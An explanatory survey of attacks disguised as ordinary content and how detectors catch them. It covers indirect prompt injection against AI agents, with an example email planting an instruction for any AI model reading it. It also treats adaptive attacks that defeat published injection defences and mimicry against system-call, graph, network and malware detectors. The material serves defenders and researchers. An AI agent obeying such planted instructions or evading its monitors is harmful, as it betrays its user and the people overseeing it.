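# Attacks on AI agents that look like normal content, and how well detectors catch them

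## How detectors judge what is normal

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by calling tools, such as a browser, an email client or a payment system. Whatever a tool returns is a tool output, and strangers write much of this material, such as web pages, shared files and incoming email. An attacker can plant text there to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Developers defend against it with detectors, which are programs that screen what an agent reads or does for signs of an attack. Many detectors model ordinary material and flag whatever differs from it, so attackers have good reason to make their attacks look ordinary. How well this disguise can work depends on how much attacks and ordinary material overlap, and on which features an attack must keep in order to function.

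### How planted text reaches an agent

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe an agent's work as a loop. The agent receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It may fetch background material from a database, and it may reason about what to do next. It then writes a tool call with the tool's name and the parameters to use. Other software runs the call, the result goes into the model's context (the running text the model works from), and the loop repeats.

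That shared context makes agents vulnerable because a language model reads commands and data as one sequence of text, whereas a conventional program takes them through separate channels. Markers divide the parts of the sequence, but nothing forces the model to treat text from an untrusted source only as data.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the week's email. In one message, a stranger describes a conference and then tells any AI assistant reading it to end its summary with a fact about penguins. If the agent does so, the injection has worked, even though the email program worked normally and the stranger had no direct access to the agent.

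In *direct* prompt injection, the malicious instruction is in the user's own prompt. Indirect injection requires less access. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker can write text into a source the agent will read, such as the body of an email, but cannot alter the agent's instructions or code. A stronger version of this attacker also knows who the user is and what format the tools expect.

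The same instruction in a tool output can be an attack in one session and legitimate in another, depending on what the user asked for. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) counts text as an injection when it asks the agent for something other than what the user requested. By this definition, a note asking colleagues to bring a laptop to a meeting is not an injection, though it reads much like one. Some legitimate tasks even require the agent to follow instructions it reads, such as when a user tells it to carry out the steps in a configuration file.

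### What a safeguard can examine

A safeguard can check the content itself before the agent reads it. This is the simplest arrangement and works with any model, but it uses only the text. A safeguard can also check the model's internal state, the numbers that the model computes while it processes the text. A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. Dong and colleagues apply theirs just before the model begins its reply.

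A detector can also examine how the agent responds to the content. One method runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the content probably caused it. Finally, a safeguard can examine the action that the agent proposes, whatever led to it. The benchmark paper *LivePI* (2026) combines this with a content check. One layer screens text before the model reads it, and a second applies fixed rules to the tool, its arguments and the session history to decide whether to allow each proposed call, send it to a human for review, or block it.

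Wang and colleagues sort 41 papers on defences by a similar scheme. They place 18 at the text level, 7 at the model level and 16 at the execution level, where the defence constrains what the agent does. Some of these defences only reword the prompt or retrain the model, so they are not detectors.

### Anomaly detectors and classifiers

Intrusion detection, an older field that looks for break-ins on computer networks, had two ways of deciding what to flag. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual for a given user or machine as suspect, and signature detection, which looks for patterns defined in advance as bad. An anomaly detector, or novelty detector, models only normal data, so it needs no examples of attacks and can catch new ones. However, it also flags unusual but innocent behaviour,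 and Axelsson notes that an attacker may gradually teach it to accept illegitimate activity as normal.

A classifier learns from labelled examples of benign and malicious data, while a signature system relies on patterns that people wrote down. Software first turns each item into features, measurable attributes such as text length or the presence of a script. The classifier combines these into a score and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Because training favors any trait that separates the two sets of examples, the classifier may rely on one that has little to do with malice.

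An item is in-distribution when it resembles the detector's normal data in the features that the detector uses. Mimicry means making malicious activity resemble benign activity in those features, an idea that began with system-call monitors. An additive attack is a restricted form of mimicry in which the attacker leaves the malicious part unchanged and only adds benign-looking material around it. A pure anomaly detector cannot catch successful mimicry, because it accepts in-distribution items. A classifier may still catch it if the labelled attacks in its training data revealed a difference that the attacker overlooked.

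### How researchers score a detector

The false-positive rate is the share of benign items a detector flags, and the true-positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of attacks it flags. A detector flags items that score above a threshold, so lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

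A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless. Suppose it scores 5% of benign items above every attack and the other 95% below every attack. Its AUROC is 0.95, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it catches no attacks. For a rare threat, the detection rate at a stated low false-positive rate is more useful to a buyer than the AUROC.

Two further measures apply to the whole agent. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is carried out. An attack that the detector misses can still fail, because the agent may ignore it. In the simulated applications that Kale and Vishwanath used, six models followed one common style of injection in 9 to 30% of runs. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with the defence in place. Both measures are needed because a defence that blocks every tool output has an ASR of zero but leaves the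 agent unable to work. Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in published results, where many defences looked effective because they suppressed what the agent read, but failed on tasks where the agent needed that content.

### The limit set by overlapping distributions

No detector can separate attacks from benign items if the two look enough alike. The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distributions of attacks and benign items differ. It is the largest difference, across all sets of possible items, between the probability that an attack falls in the set and the probability that a benign item does. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap.

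A detector at a fixed threshold flags some set of items. Its true-positive rate is the probability that an attack falls in that set, and its false-positive rate is the same probability for a benign item. The gap between them cannot exceed the largest possible gap, so

TPR − FPR ≤ TV.

If the total variation distance (TV) between attacks and benign items is 0.2, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate catches at most 21% of attacks, because its catch rate can't exceed its false-positive rate plus TV. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, traces this limit to Le Cam's lemma, a statistical result that the two error rates of the best test add up to 1 − TV. Here that sum is 0.8, so a detector that flags 1% of benign items misses at least 79% of attacks.

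The corresponding limit on AUROC comes from Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* Their subject was the difference between human and machine writing, but they state the theorem for any two distributions. The curve of true positives against false positives can never rise above the line FPR + TV, nor above 1. The part of the unit square that this rules out is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting its area gives

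AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

For TV = 0.2, the triangle has an area of 0.8²/2 = 0.32, so the AUROC is at most 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. The same two formulas give the other rows below.

| Distance between benign items and attacks (TV) | Most attacks any detector can catch at 1% false positives | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6% | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 21% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 0.88 |
| 0.89 | 90% | 0.99 |

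A detector can catch 90% of attacks at 1% false positives (the last row) only if the two distributions hardly overlap. Sadasivan and colleagues also show that their bound is tight, meaning that for any benign distribution, some other distribution and some detector meet it exactly. They give evidence that better language models can bring the two distributions closer together. In their estimates, larger versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced output closer to ordinary web text than smaller versions did. An attacker who drafts with a strong model presumably benefits in the same way.

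Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has more than one sample to judge. If several independent items all come from the same source, small differences accumulate and the distance between the two collections grows. An inequality in their proof implies that, at TV = 0.2 per item, a test that counts suspicious items across 200 independent samples makes each kind of error less than 2% of the time. Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in a document depend on one another and that many samples are often not available. Their objection also applies to agents, because one email may be the whole attack. The argument for using many samples is stronger for a company that sees the same campaign reach thousands of mailboxes.

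### Why the limit does not settle the matter

The theorem takes the distance as given and does not establish how small an attacker can make it. An attacker cannot just copy the benign distribution, because a message drawn at random from ordinary mail does not redirect an agent. The need to redirect the agent may make attack messages detectably different from ordinary mail.

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017), a study of malicious PDF files, calls such traces conserved features. Changing any one of them alone breaks the attack. One detector in the study records which of 6,087 structural paths a PDF contains. These paths describe how objects inside the file connect. Only 8 of them are conserved, including the path to a script that runs when someone opens the file and paths to the parts of the document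 that the script relies on.

Ordinary statistics does not reliably find conserved features. When Tong and colleagues had a standard method pick the 8 most useful features for telling malicious files from benign ones, only 3 of its choices were conserved. Many strong statistical signals come from an attacker's laziness, such as leaving the author field of a PDF blank, which the attacker can quickly fix. Conserved features are harder to remove but may be common in benign files too. A detector that used only the 8 conserved features did poorly when it had to keep false alarms low, and some attacks evaded it by exploiting flaws in how the software extracted the features. Conserved features are therefore better treated as one part of a detector, which is how Tong and colleagues used them in their tests on PDF malware.

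An attack may have features it cannot work without, such as a link or attachment in spam, or certain database commands in an attack on a database. For an attack on an agent, the wording of the injection is a poor candidate, because the same request can be phrased in countless ways. But an attacker who wants money moved needs the agent to call the payment tool with a recipient the user did not choose, which gives a detector that monitors actions a reliable sign to look for. An attacker who only wants to slant a summary needs no such call, so the detector has much less evidence to work with.

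The distance also depends on what the detector reads. If it reads only a few features, the two distributions may overlap far more than they would for complete items. Watermarked text, for example, contains a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. A reader may notice nothing unusual, but the distributions of watermarked and ordinary text are far apart for a detector that can measure the pattern. For agents, adding context often helps. A request to send the invoice to a new address may have identical wording in an honest email and a fraudulent one, so TV is zero for a detector that reads only that sentence. The two cases can become distinguishable if the detector also reads the user's request, the sender's history and the proposed payment.

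The value of TV for the mail or web pages that agents read is unknown, and estimating it from samples of text is extremely hard, as Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge. But the inequality also gives a lower bound on TV from a detector's measured performance. If a detector catches 95% of a set of attacks at 1% false positives, TV is at least 0.94 for those attacks and that benign data.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

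Even a good detector's alarms can be nearly all false if attacks are rare enough. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks, has a false-positive rate of 1%, and checks a million tool outputs. If 1% of the outputs are attacks, it catches 9,500 of the 10,000 and also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 benign outputs, so about 49% of its alarms are real. If only 0.01% are attacks, the same detector catches 95 of the 100 and raises 9,999 false alarms, so about 1% of its alarms are real.

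Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection, using an imagined installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate has to fall to 1 in 100,000 before two thirds of the alarms are real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms are real. Improving the detection rate barely helps, because benign records far outnumber intrusion records. Based on research on operators in power stations and paper mills, Axelsson suggested that most people have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

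Measured rates of injection differ widely by setting. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) searched nearly 200,000 real resumes for hidden injections, and Kale and Vishwanath put the resulting rate close to 1%. For the open web, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or about 8 per million. At that rate, the detector above would raise about 1,300 false alarms for each real one. The web figure is probably too low, because Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrases and checked the matches by hand. This method misses injections that use other wording, including the ones that best resemble normal content.

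The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to the flagged item. If the detector blocks it, the agent becomes less useful. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, an agent that reads 50 benign tool outputs per task will have at least one blocked in about 40% of tasks, assuming independent errors. If the detector only sends the item to a slower second check, a higher rate is tolerable. Kale and Vishwanath calculated the checking time for probes, assuming that 1% of outputs carry attacks and each check takes one second. At its default threshold, a probe with standard training sent a median of 315,000 outputs per million to the second check, which would take about 88 hours. Better training data reduced that to 74,000 outputs and 21 hours.

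### Static and adaptive tests

All of these numbers measure a detector against one particular collection of attacks. In a static test, the researchers fix that collection in advance, often by reusing injections from earlier work. In an adaptive test, they change the attack in response to the defence. The distance TV is constant in a static test, but an adaptive attacker searches for an attack that lowers it and still works. Tong and colleagues describe this as a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker replies, a step that static tests leave out.

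A defence can score well on a static set of attacks without being able to stop new ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that public collections of attacks are small and that developers often build or train their defences on similar examples, so a defence may have learned only the collection. A system that handles only familiar cases is still of some use in most areas of machine learning, but an attacker can search for unfamiliar ones. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and raised the rate above 90% for the majority. Static testing still persists. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 attack papers used automated search to produce injections, while defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on hand-written templates.

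Tests described as "adaptive" vary widely in strength. The attacker may know everything about the model, see only the detector's scores, or see only the final output, and may have a handful of attempts or days of computing time. Tests also differ in what the attack adapts to. Dong and colleagues tested their probes with a search that rewrote injections and kept those that compromised the agent. Such a search favours injections that work on the agent, but it favours those that evade the probe only if the probe's score also counts in the selection. A defence that survives one adaptive attack may also fail against the next, as did several of the PDF detectors that Tong and colleagues had hardened against a single attack program. A failed attack is stronger evidence for a defence when the attacker knew more, had more attempts or computing time, and was freer to change the attack.

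## System-call and network monitors

Researchers first described mimicry as an attack on monitors that watch running programs for signs of a break-in. Many track system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, send data or start another program. A program tends to make different calls once an attacker controls it, so comparing them with a record of its normal calls should reveal the change. Later monitors applied the same idea to processor measurements, graphs of system activity and network traffic. How easily an attacker could avoid detection depended mostly on what the detector's record of normal behaviour left out.

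### What stide records

Forrest and colleagues built the best-known early monitor, stide (short for sequence time-delay embedding), in the 1990s. It slides a fixed-length window, often six system calls long, along the log of a normal run and stores every sequence it finds. It then slides the same window along new activity and flags any sequence it has not stored.

Suppose a program copies a short file. It opens the file, reads a block, writes it to the copy, reads again to check for more data, and closes the file. The next day it copies a file with two blocks, so its log is open, read, write, read, write, read, close.

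| Window length | Sequences stored from the first run | New sequences in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | open-read, read-write, write-read, read-close | none |
| 3 | open-read-write, read-write-read, write-read-close | write-read-write |

With a window of three calls, stide raises a false alarm when the program copies a longer file, but with a window of two it does not. At either length, it stores only the names of the calls, so the log would be the same if the program copied a payroll file instead of the usual shopping list. Similarly, a monitor that logged an agent's tool calls by name, without the recipients of its emails, would miss a change of recipient.

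Li and Das (2018), in *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors*, use the term "minimum foreign sequence" for a case like write-read-write, which is absent from the normal data although all its shorter parts occur there. They prove that stide detects an attack exactly when the window is at least as long as the attack's shortest foreign sequence. To avoid false alarms, the window must also be shorter than any foreign sequence in new harmless activity. Both conditions hold when

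a ≤ w < b,

where w is the window length, a is the length of the shortest foreign sequence in the attack, and b is the length of the shortest one in new benign runs. In the copying example b is 3, so the longest window without a false alarm is 2, and any attack whose shortest foreign sequence has three or more calls escapes it. In the attack recordings that Li and Das studied, a window of two was enough for most attacks, but one attack on the mail program sendmail needed six.

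### Wagner and Soto's attack, and a reply

Wagner and Soto introduced the mimicry attack in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002). Their attacker already runs code inside the monitored program and knows which call sequences are normal there. Goyal, Han and colleagues explain in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023) that such an attacker can add system calls that have no effect, so that the whole sequence matches approved ones and the attack still works. In the inequality, this makes a larger than w. The defender can lengthen the window, but false alarms begin once w reaches b.

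Wagner and Soto showed that evasion was possible but did not measure a success rate over many attacks. Other researchers repeated and extended the result, and Goyal and colleagues write that it cast doubt on whether a whole generation of anomaly detectors was practical.

Li and Das reply that mimicry may be harder than it looks, because one foreign sequence is enough to raise an alarm and the attacker has to hide all of them. They found between 2 and 78 distinct minimum foreign sequences per run in recorded attacks. Two runs of an attack on a screen-locking program had 68 each, but two runs of another attack had only 2 and 5. None of these attacks was designed to evade stide, and Li and Das did not test a mimicry attack. One misplaced call can also produce several overlapping foreign sequences, so the number of changes an attacker needs may be well below the count.

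Li and Das also note that an attacker may not need to hide if they can make a program behave in unusual but harmless ways during the intrusion, because the real alarm may get lost among false ones.

### How padding can backfire

Stide checks only whether a sequence of system calls has occurred before, so an attacker can add harmless calls with little extra risk of detection. Adding calls is riskier against a detector that measures quantities, because such a detector can flag too much activity as well as too little.

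Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2014), in *Unsupervised Anomaly-based Malware Detection using Hardware Features*, built an anomaly detector from a processor's performance counters, which count low-level events such as memory writes and wrongly predicted jumps. They trained it on normal runs of Internet Explorer 8 and Adobe's PDF reader, then attacked both programs with known exploits. For Internet Explorer, the detector flagged every time slice in which an exploit was running, with a false-positive rate of 1.1%.

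Tang and colleagues then tried to evade their own detector, assuming an attacker who knew which four events it counted. The exploit's first stage, a small piece of code that downloads the rest of the malware, stood out because its counts were unusually low, so they padded it with instructions that had no effect. The anomaly scores fell towards normal, then rose again as the padding became excessive. At worst, padding reduced the detector's AUROC by 6.5%.

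The padding worked poorly because the attacker could raise only one of the four event counts, memory writes, on its own. Padding any of the others changed several counts at once. The attacker also had little space, since first-stage code is typically a few bytes to about 300 bytes long. Blending in is therefore hard when a detector's features depend on one another and the attacker has little room to add material, though someone who writes a web page for an agent to read has far more room.

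Stronger attacks could exceed the 6.5% figure. Tang and colleagues inserted one type of padding at a time, at random positions, and expected a combination of types to do more damage. They also did not build the attack they considered most powerful, which intersperses working code from the target program.

Another proposed defence is to keep the choice of events secret. If the defender picks 4 events from a pool of 10 and one of 4 observation lengths, there are 840 possible detectors, and a pool of 20 events gives 19,380. Secrecy gives less protection than that many unrelated detectors would, because many of the detectors share events and the same padding may work against several of them.

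### Graphs of system activity

Newer monitors keep more context than a short window of calls. A provenance graph represents each process, file and network connection as a node, and each operation between them as an edge. The graph can link a suspicious program to the web page it came from, even when many steps separate them.

Goyal and colleagues tested whether this context stops mimicry. They used five anomaly detectors that read such graphs (StreamSpot, Unicorn, ProvDetector, Pagoda and one based on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal data) and more than 100 attack graphs from public datasets. Their attacker controls a process on the machine, knows that a graph-based detector is in use, can sample the machine's normal activity and can take any number of extra actions. The attack only adds activity, surrounding the malicious steps with actions typical of legitimate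 programs. It succeeded 100% of the time against all five detectors, and it also worked in live demonstrations and against several detectors used together.

The detectors failed because of how they compress graphs. A full graph is too large to compare directly, so each detector cuts it into pieces and summarises them. StreamSpot replaces names with general types, so a password file and a holiday photo both become "file", and it combines all the pieces into one short vector. It raises an alarm if the vector lies more than three standard deviations from the centre of every cluster of normal graphs. With enough added activity, the benign pieces outweigh the malicious ones in the vector. ProvDetector keeps only a fixed number of the rarest paths through the graph, but it also failed.

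Goyal and colleagues also ran RL-S2V, a general-purpose program that learns by trial and error how to alter a graph so that a classifier mislabels it. After seven days it had not once evaded StreamSpot, a relatively simple detector. A developer who had tested StreamSpot only against RL-S2V would have wrongly concluded that it was robust.

### Replies that reuse the graph attack

*Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026), which proposes a new graph-based detector, says that the attack by Goyal and colleagues suits detectors that judge a large part of the graph at once, whereas many newer ones judge single nodes or edges. An earlier benchmark had found these local detectors largely unaffected, and a rerun of the attack for the paper gave the same result. The added edges probably made individual nodes behave oddly, which is what a local detector looks for.

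These results show that local detectors resist this particular attack. The results are weak evidence about mimicry in general, because the attack distorts a summary that local detectors do not compute. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* concludes that the attack is not directly suitable for evaluating local detectors.

*ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) is a local detector whose developers relied on the same attack. It ties a node's behaviour to its identity, meaning the name of a process or file or the port number of a connection. From normal logs, it learns the typical behaviour for each identity and a radius around it that includes about 98% of benign examples. It flags a node that falls outside the radius for its own identity, or whose behaviour is closest to that of another identity. For example, it raises an alarm if a process called nginx, a web server, starts to behave like a file-search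 tool. Benign activity that an attacker copies can therefore trigger an alarm, because what is normal for a browser may be abnormal for a web server.

Yan and colleagues ran Goyal and colleagues' released attack code on one dataset and found that detection remained stable. They did not adapt the attack to ProvAgent's identity checks, so the result does not cover an attacker who knows about those checks.

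Even without mimicry, ProvAgent flagged only 19 of the 72 malicious nodes in that dataset. It also raised 1,941 false alarms, so about 99% of its alarms were false before its second stage, a team of language-model agents, investigated them. MAGIC, a rival detector, caught 63 malicious nodes but flagged 79,766 benign ones. Most of ProvAgent's false alarms involved programs with different names but similar behaviour. For example, the commands for moving a file and for pausing make almost the same system calls. Identity adds useful evidence only where programs with different names behave differently.

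*Incorporating Gradients to Rules* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector called CAPTAIN, which applies rules to each event as it arrives. Following the same general approach as Goyal and colleagues, it copied benign events from normal data and assigned them to a malicious file. Adding fewer than ten such events sharply lowered the anomaly score from FLASH, a neural-network detector, although FLASH still caught the attack. CAPTAIN's score did not change. Later harmless events cannot cancel an alarm that CAPTAIN has already raised, and CAPTAIN uses normal data only to reduce false alarms. But the paper shows this result for one malicious file in one dataset, and the added events were not designed to evade CAPTAIN's rules.

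*SoK* (2026), a survey of intrusion detection on individual computers, describes an analysis in which small changes to commands evaded many detection rules written in Sigma, a public format. The survey concludes that neither learned nor rule-based detectors were robust by construction in the settings researchers had tested. It also distinguishes mimicry, which leaves an accurate log of normal-looking behaviour, from attacks that delete or falsify the log. The developers of ProvAgent and CAPTAIN both assume that an attacker cannot tamper with the log.

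### Blending into network traffic

Network monitors examine the traffic between machines. Some read each packet's payload, or contents, and model features such as how often each byte value occurs. An attacker can try to blend in by adding bytes until a malicious packet has the usual byte frequencies. Tang and colleagues cite Anagram, a payload detector from 2006, among the systems that use secret randomisation against mimicry, so that the attacker does not know exactly what to match.

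The detector in *IDSMorph* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the size, timing and direction of packets, but not their payloads. It also records which machines use which services. In ten Google searches, packet sizes had a correlation of about 0.99 from one search to the next, compared with about 0.6 for payloads. This regularity allows a tight model of normal traffic, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it also gives attackers a predictable pattern to copy.

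IDSMorph therefore adds patterns of service access. It compares each connection with normal use of the same service and of similar services on other servers. It also compares the client, the machine that made the connection, with other clients, both within the service and across services. It raises an alarm if any of these four comparisons shows a large enough difference. When Fu and colleagues replaced the separate comparisons with a single model of normal traffic, detection fell by almost 30 points on a 100-point scale.

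Fu and colleagues first tested IDSMorph and 16 older methods against three disguises: sending traffic through layers of encrypted proxies, randomising packet sizes while sending slowly, and matching the packet lengths and byte distribution of normal traffic. IDSMorph's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, fell by less than 2 points, while the older methods' scores fell by more than 66.

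Two further tests used closer imitation. In the packet-level test, an attacker with full knowledge of benign traffic patterns made malicious connections resemble them, and IDSMorph's F1 score fell by less than 2 points. In the interaction-level test, the attacker also imitated how legitimate users interact with services, and the score fell by less than 3 points. If F1 fell from 100 to 97 with no new false alarms, the detector would miss about 6% of malicious connections.

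The interaction-level test is stronger evidence than the ProvAgent test because Fu and colleagues built the attack to imitate the kind of behaviour that their new detector examines. But the attack was only partly adaptive because, by their description, the attacker copied legitimate users without using IDSMorph's scores to refine the imitation. The simulated sessions also still differed from real multi-step sessions, and the detector could use those differences.

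Fu and colleagues also ran IDSMorph for a month in a research organisation, where testers chose their own attacks and timing. It achieved an F1 score of 99.99 across 2.27 billion traffic records, although less than 0.0005% of the traffic was malicious. The attacks included infrequent signals to a control server, which are hard to spot, but also password guessing and floods of traffic, which are conspicuous.

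IDSMorph treats the largest cluster of similar behaviour as normal, so it depends on benign traffic outnumbering malicious traffic. Fu and colleagues assume the attacker controls fewer than half of the devices, and they list sustained traffic poisoning and coordinated imitation across services as remaining limitations. If an attacker matched normal behaviour in all four comparisons, the overlap bound would rule out reliable detection.

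## Malware detectors and added benign content

Malware detectors decide whether a program, phone app or document carries harmful code. Many are classifiers that inspect a file without running it, which takes little enough computation to do for very large numbers of files. They extract a file's features, such as the permissions an app requests or the functions it calls, and weigh those that suggest malice against those that suggest the file is harmless. An attacker who cannot remove the suspicious features can often outweigh them by adding harmless ones, much as attackers hid from program monitors by padding their attacks with harmless system calls.

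### How benign features cancel malicious ones

Suppose a detector scores a file by summing points for its features and raises an alarm at a score of 1 or more. A malicious feature adds 3 points, and each benign feature subtracts 0.5. A file with only one malicious feature scores 3. If the attacker adds five benign features, the score falls to 3 − 5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the detector no longer raises an alarm, although the malicious code still works. A detector that used the highest feature value instead of the sum would still score the file 3, no matter how many benign features the attacker added.

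Developers design malware detectors to count benign evidence because it prevents false alarms. Permission to send text messages is suspicious in a torch app but ordinary in a messaging app, and the messaging app's other features help a detector tell the two apart. Benign documents can lower a prompt-injection score in the same way.

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) shows that many neural networks contain the same kind of sum. The first layer has a column of weights for each feature and adds together the columns for all the features present in a file. This gives a list of totals, called channels, some of which move the verdict towards malware and others towards benign. Adding features can lower a malware channel or raise a benign one. In DeepDrebin, an Android malware detector, malware channels were active 28% of the time before the strongest attack and 13% after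 it, while benign channels went from 18% to 29%.

Detectors built from decision trees do not add up features in this way, but a tree can still branch towards "benign" when it finds a harmless feature. The strongest attack Herzog and colleagues ran evaded ordinary tree-based detectors every time.

### From spam filters to phone apps

Spammers used this trick early. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), studied two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was naive Bayes, then the most popular type. It compares how often each word occurs in the two kinds of mail and adds up the logarithms:

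score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

A word more common in legitimate mail than in spam contributes a negative number. The other filter, a maximum entropy model, also adds up word weights, but training sets them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Lowd and Meek set both filters to flag 10% of legitimate mail, then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

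| Attacker's access to the filter | Test emails sent (naive Bayes / maximum entropy) | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, words chosen from public text | 0 / 0 | 112 | 149 |
| Sees whether test emails pass, short search | 3,083 / 4,262 | 59 | 20 |
| Sees whether test emails pass, long search | 61,982 / 68,987 | 29 | 9 |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in ordinary use, but it was much easier to evade once the attacker could send test emails. It gave some words such large negative weights that adding a few of them to a spam message was enough to evade it. When Lowd and Meek trained a version with smaller weights, the attacks needed 60 to 100% more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam because so many spammers had already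 used them.

Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. Their attacks had cut the amount of blocked spam by 63% to nearly 100%. After retraining on a sample that included the disguised spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attacks. But this works only if the filter's operator can retrain faster than spammers can find new words, and Lowd and Meek assumed that the operator can.

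*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) tested attacks on PDFRate, a deployed detector of malicious PDF files. It considered attackers who lacked full knowledge of the system and had to rely on what they could learn from available sources. According to Herzog and colleagues, inserting content into malicious files reduced PDFRate's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. Tong and colleagues report that the released attack software makes only 30 versions of each file, modelled on 30 benign documents, and keeps the best. PDFRate was vulnerable because it relied on features such as file size, author name and keyword counts, many of which an attacker can change without touching the malicious code.

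On Android, Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted code from benign apps into malicious ones. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works for an attacker who learns only whether the detector labels each version malicious or benign. The attack program was trained against a stand-in detector, which had itself been trained on different data from the target, and then had 20 attempts per app against the real target. Across seven detectors and three sets of features, it made 78.8% of the malware that all seven detectors had originally caught pass as benign. The rate was 96.6% when the stand-in had the same design, features and training period as the target, and 73.0% when all three differed.

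The attack still succeeded 59.4% of the time when it chose code fragments at random and submitted the result at random moments. Its success therefore depended more on having benign code to add than on choosing that code skillfully.

### Changing a vector and changing a program

A detector turns each file into a vector, a list of numbers that records its features. Researchers often simulate an attack by changing those numbers directly, which is much easier than producing a working file that has them. For example, a simulation can change an Android permission from 1 to 0, but removing that permission from a real app may disable the code that steals the user's messages. Features also depend on one another. Adding an object to a PDF makes the file larger, so a simulation that adds an object and reduces the file size may produce a vector that no real PDF could have.

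McFadden and colleagues call this the inverse mapping problem: software can compute a vector from a program, but there is no general way to go back from a vector to a program. They use four conditions, proposed by Pierazzi and colleagues, for a realistic attack:

- The attacker must be able to make the change in practice.
- The malware must still do its job.
- The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
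- The change must survive any cleaning that the defender does before analysis.

Most attacks on malware detectors add code rather than remove it, because adding code meets the second condition more easily. Transplanted code usually brings other features with it, so the attacker cannot choose exactly which feature values change. McFadden et al. and Herzog et al. both used code fragments from real apps, whose effects on the features had been worked out in advance. This kept their simulations close to what an attacker could build.

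Simulated attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Tong and colleagues retrained a PDF detector called SL2013 against altered vectors, then attacked it with EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDFs. EvadeML has access to the detector's scores, tries up to about 960 versions of each file, and uses a sandbox (an isolated test machine) to check that the malware still works. The retrained detector withstood the attack on only 62% of files, up from 16% before retraining. When they retrained it on EvadeML's output instead, it withstood the attack on 96%.

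### Retraining on disguised malware

Adversarial training means generating disguised malware, adding it to the training data with the correct label, and repeating this as new disguises appear. The detector learns the disguises it was trained on but can miss others. PDF detectors retrained on malware disguised by the EvadeML attack gained near-complete protection against EvadeML, but most of those detectors then caught none of the malware disguised by MalGAN, an attack that only adds features and uses only the detector's verdicts.

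Tong and colleagues did better by using conserved features, which malware cannot lose without breaking. They reused the simulated attack on vectors but did not let it change these features. This raised robustness against EvadeML from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost, a later version of the same detector. Both also withstood MalGAN completely. The restriction probably helps because it removes impossible examples, such as a script-based attack with no script, so training focuses on disguises an attacker could use.

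Tong and colleagues attacked the conserved features themselves by writing the names of key PDF objects in an alternative encoding, which a version of PDFRate failed to recognise. A detector that used only conserved features then missed every malicious file, but one that used all the features, and had trained with the conserved ones held fixed, still caught 98%. However, the hardened detectors lost some accuracy on ordinary files when they had to keep false alarms very low.

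McFadden and colleagues tested how well adversarial training protects Android malware detectors. They put seven detectors through 15 rounds of attack and retraining, then tested them against attackers with full access to each detector. Attackers' success rates fell to 9.9% with REPLICANT, the attack used in training, and 16.3% with APG, an attack not used in training that adds whichever fragment lowers the detector's score most. When the detectors were trained against APG instead, APG succeeded 35.6% of the time and REPLICANT 62.4%. APG tends to reuse a few effective fragments, so it gave the detectors less variety to learn from.

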